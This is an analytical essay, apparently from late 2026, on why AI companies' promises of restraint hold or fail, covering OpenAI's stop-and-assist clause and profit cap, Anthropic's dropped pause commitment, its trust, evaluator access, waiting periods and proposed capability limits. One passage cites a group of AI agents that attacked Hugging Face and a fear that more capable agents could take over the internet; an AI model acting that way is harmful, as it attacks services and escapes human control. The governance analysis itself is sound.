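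The US government also opposes slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His argument is stronger against a general pause than against the clause, because if OpenAI stopped competing with the leading American project and gave it staff and computers, that project might get stronger. But the clause isn't limited to American projects, and OpenAI would face much greater opposition in Washington if the leading project were Chinese.

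### What OpenAI's leaders have said

OpenAI seems to have last clearly defended the clause in public in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023. Altman left it out of the safeguards he described to the Senate three months later, and none of the directors who considered merging with Anthropic that November is known to have cited it. The 2025 agreements are the only later sign of a formal commitment, and they cover the Charter as a whole.

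Recent statements point in different directions. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" if one takes the stakes seriously, which is close to the spirit of the Charter. But he was calling for restraint across the whole field, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned at the time that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. On 30 November Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition leads to progress, gives people more choice and makes power harder to concentrate. People who believe that will be reluctant to remove a major competitor from the race, although Altman and Brockman also proposed limits on how capable AI should become in the same post.

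OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any decision about whether a rival meets the condition, or named anyone responsible for making one. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. In September 2026 the group asked it to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe its preparations. The planned sale of shares could make the question harder to avoid, because a company going public in the United States has to tell buyers about the main risks to their investment. A promise to stop competing at the most valuable moment in the company's history would be an obvious risk to disclose.

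## What makes a promise of restraint last?

A company is most tempted to break a promise of restraint when the promise matters most. The promises made by OpenAI and its rival Anthropic suggest two reasons such promises fail. Restraint can put a company at too great a disadvantage if rivals don't match it, and a company may be free to rewrite a promise it no longer likes. The hardest promises to escape were those that gave somebody outside management a right that the company had to buy back.

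### Promises that cost something

Any lab can claim to be careful. The political scientist Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what only they know if others think they have a reason to lie. One solution is a costly signal, a statement or action that would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied four kinds of costly signal to AI:

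- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment and would lose face by breaking it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
- Installment costs: the sender keeps paying in the future, for example by submitting to regular verification.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back, for example by investing in AI models that are easier to interpret.

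OpenAI gave up almost nothing by publishing the stop-and-assist clause in 2018, and breaking it would damage OpenAI's reputation only if people could see the breach. Suppose any lab gains 10, in recruits and goodwill, by looking careful, and loses 1 by publishing the clause. A lab that never intends to stop will publish it too, unless it expects to lose more than 9 later. If outsiders could always prove a breach, a penalty just above 9 would deter that lab. If they could prove it only one time in five, the penalty would have to be above 45. The clause's vagueness makes a breach harder to prove, so the clause is both harder to enforce and weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended.

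The profit cap was a more expensive signal. Investors pay less for a capped stake, so OpenAI gave up some money in 2019 and more in each later funding round. This best fits the category of installment costs. But returns above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit, so the organization as a whole gave up less than its investors did. A company can also stop paying installments, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap in October 2025.

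CSET's brief used Anthropic as an example of installment costs, because Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. (Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out.) The delay was good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted at the time, but much weaker evidence of what they would do three years later, with a far larger business to protect.

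### Why companies drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a premium because it expects to make more money by running the company less responsibly. A shareholder might give up $1,000 to prevent this, but if their decision has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the outcome, the harm weighs on them like the loss of a tenth of a cent, so almost everyone sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and abandon the commitments before a bidder appears.

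*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but left themselves exposed to employees and technology suppliers, whom they paid partly in equity. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profits as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' equity. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from Microsoft's servers.

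This theory fits the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 well. It explains the end of the profit cap less well, because the pressure to end the cap came largely from new investors who could refuse to put in money. These investors were closer to the ordinary shareholders in Hart and Zingales's theory, although they got their way without a takeover bid.

The chapter also considers financial penalties for drift. A company could pay staff in shares whose number depends on its safety record, as judged by an outside referee. Such awards usually run for about three years, but harm from a researcher's work might appear much later. A company could instead take on debt that converts into shares if its founders abandon their mission. Existing owners would then own less of the company, which would give them a reason to oppose the change. It would be hard, however, to find lenders who care enough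 about the mission to accept a low return.

According to the chapter, this is harder for private companies, which can't raise money from the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic both now plan to sell shares publicly. That would give them more potential lenders, but also thousands of small shareholders, the people whose behavior worried Hart and Zingales.

### Guardians who can overrule investors

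A company can try to prevent drift by appointing people to guard its mission. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, found only three for-profit businesses that had ever given such guardians the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). They argue that guardians can hurt investors and bring about what they were trying to prevent.

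When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's license. Seven US states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though other causes may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had opposed. Unilever later separated from the ice cream business.

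Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe company, but lost their seats while he kept his job. Fried said that all the board members who cared about safety had gone. That is an overstatement, since Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would be safer today if the board had done nothing.

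Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose only beneficiary is the company's public purpose, holds special shares that let it elect a majority of the directors. But a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it chose. Fried expects trustees who know this to back off when investors strongly object, so "they can't go too far".

That may be a good way to keep guardians in office, but it makes them less useful for a promise like the stop-and-assist clause. Ordering a company to step aside for a rival would cost investors more than almost anything else a guardian could do. Trustees could probably get Anthropic to test a model for another month, but investors would surely try to remove trustees who ordered it to stop competing.

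The trust has other weaknesses. According to the Harvard chapter, the trustees serve one-year terms and choose each other, and by early 2025 two had left without being replaced. Anthropic and its larger shareholders can sue trustees who break the trust's terms, but the chapter notes that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing a strategy that is profitable but unsafe.

In October 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had filed to go public under a structure that would give a company owned by its seven founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. If those votes count in a decision to end the trust, outside investors could no longer end it alone, and its survival would depend mainly on the founders, who also lead Anthropic.

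### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

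OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, whereas Anthropic's revised policy applies only when Anthropic is ahead. Each company judges its own position, so if OpenAI believed it was leading and Anthropic believed it was second, neither would have to slow down.

OpenAI's rules for dangerous models also depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

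Letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker makes some sense, because expensive safeguards achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But it also means one reckless developer can lower everyone's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 45% and still be the more careful company. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk prevents a drop that large. The duty to announce the change is more useful, since outsiders would at least know when to object.

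### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, though he wrote that this didn't mean halting training. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Of these, Anthropic committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators.

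Rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". None of these statements set a speed or a date, though Altman did match Anthropic's specific promise about evaluators.

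Altman went further in a Fortune interview released the same day, saying that OpenAI couldn't advance capabilities much more without more progress on safety. When asked why the leading labs didn't meet to agree on a plan, he said "I think that will happen". Oreskovic (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that nobody had explained whether such a pact would stop work or only slow it, or how the companies would check on each other. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI was still proposing that labs agree on limits.

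The companies have begun to carry out the promise about evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

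Critics doubted the motives behind the September statements. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their statements would otherwise look like a bid to capture regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that affects everyone equally preserves the leader's position, so Anthropic had less to lose from one than its rivals did.

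### Fourteen days and six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic, acting alone, announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future AI more capable (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei suggested that a law should initially set the period at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic's own period could also grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

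Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, Anthropic's promised waiting periods might delay that by only 84 days in total. The longer periods Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. Both figures overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model while it waits. The promise also covers only the time after training, so it doesn't clearly stop Anthropic from using an unfinished version of the new model for research.

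Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step. Outsiders would find it hard to check without the evaluators, who could in principle see which model Anthropic's researchers are using. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

Anthropic gave up more by delaying the training run. It was due to start pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

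Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving staff is harder to fake than a statement of concern, because those people are no longer making the next model more capable. The company paused the general release of new advanced models as well, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

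Still, a delay can be a normal part of a company's schedule. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and computers for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but Anthropic could settle the question by letting its evaluators confirm that it had planned to start pretraining in November.

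The announcement also shows the limits of Anthropic's restraint. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he didn't indicate what evidence would change his mind. For now he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence, and that it doesn't need to be first to set a good example. Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

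### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI didn't promise to stop at any particular level if other companies refused, so the proposal doesn't yet bind it to anything.

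The idea needs a way to measure capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Companies could measure perplexity before releasing a model, and an outside evaluator could repeat the test on text the model hadn't seen.

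Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based only on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions, so the limit might slow progress in prediction but speed up progress through reinforcement learning.

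OpenAI raised a similar idea in May 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. Three and a half years later, OpenAI has a possible way to measure that growth, but the developers have not agreed on a limit.

### Comparing the promises

A promise like these could last longer if outsiders can see when it applies, someone other than the company judges whether the company has kept it, rivals make the same promise, and the company gives something up in advance and can't easily change the terms.

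The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues for promises with a visible trigger. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises particular safeguards if its AI reaches a particular capability. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives, and the company knows what it has to prepare. The stop-and-assist clause has this form, but its trigger depends on a forecast.

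| Promise | Can outsiders see when it applies? | Who judges it? | Have rivals matched it? | Did the company pay in advance? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | No | OpenAI | No | Very little | OpenAI, unless a state objects |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Yes, once OpenAI pays investors | The nonprofit, under state supervision | No | Yes, by raising money on worse terms | The nonprofit and investors together |
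| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026 | Partly, from tests of its models | Anthropic | Partly | Very little | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's trust | It always applies | The trustees | OpenAI has a similar foundation | Yes, by giving up some control | Shareholders, by a large majority |
| Access for evaluators | It always applies | METR and other evaluators | Yes, by OpenAI | Partly, by giving up secrecy | Each company |
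| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Partly | Anthropic, though evaluators could check | No known match | No, it pays after each model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Yes, it lasts until January | Anthropic, though evaluators could check | No known match | Yes, at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perhaps, from perplexity | Undecided | The plan requires it | No | The companies that sign |

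None of these promises has all five features. Access for evaluators comes closest to having an independent judge and a matching promise from a rival, but it only reveals what a company is doing and doesn't slow the company down. Its main value is that evaluators could check whether companies keep the other promises. OpenAI's shared limits could have most of the features if governments wrote them into law.

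### Rivals or rewriting?

Kaplan said the promise to pause was dropped because rivals weren't showing the same restraint. If promises generally fail for that reason, they should last only as long as competitors match them, however hard they are to change. But if promises fail because companies can rewrite them, a promise that is hard to change should last even when no competitor matches it.

The profit cap partly supports each view. No major rival adopted one, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to remove it. But the cap gave the nonprofit a legal right that two attorneys general could defend, so OpenAI had to offer shares and a safety veto in exchange. Anthropic published a new policy that dropped its promise to pause, and nobody outside the company could demand anything in return. Making a promise hard to change may be worthwhile even if the company eventually drops it, because the company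 has to give something up to do so.

The history of Anthropic's promise also complicates Kaplan's explanation. By September 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would do so. Rivals had copied the idea, though not necessarily the willingness to stop alone. If Anthropic had expected rivals to follow, it could have made its 2023 policy conditional on their doing so. Instead it added that condition when its unconditional promise became hard to keep.

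Ben & Jerry's is evidence that hard-to-change terms are not enough on their own. Its directors had a contract, couldn't easily be removed and chose their own successors. Its parent company, Unilever, still found ways around them, because they controlled the brand's social mission but not Unilever itself. The dispute had nothing to do with competitors showing less restraint.

The two explanations probably work together, since a company needs both a reason to break a promise and a way to do it. Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that competition gives a company a strong reason to abandon a promise, and a 50% chance that the company is able to. The promise then has an 18% chance of lasting six years. Halving either figure raises this to 45%, and halving both raises it to 68%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a promise is more likely to last with both matching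 promises from rivals and a strong outside enforcer than with just one of them.

There are too few cases to measure either effect. Fried and Reiter had three companies to study, and Fried thinks Anthropic's structure would need ten or fifteen years of success before anyone copied it. Sutskever and Mira Murati each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and both chose not to appoint guardians. The promises in the table come from two companies, and Amodei had a part in both the stop-and-assist clause and Anthropic's pledges. By early December 2026, the pledges from that autumn were less than three months old.
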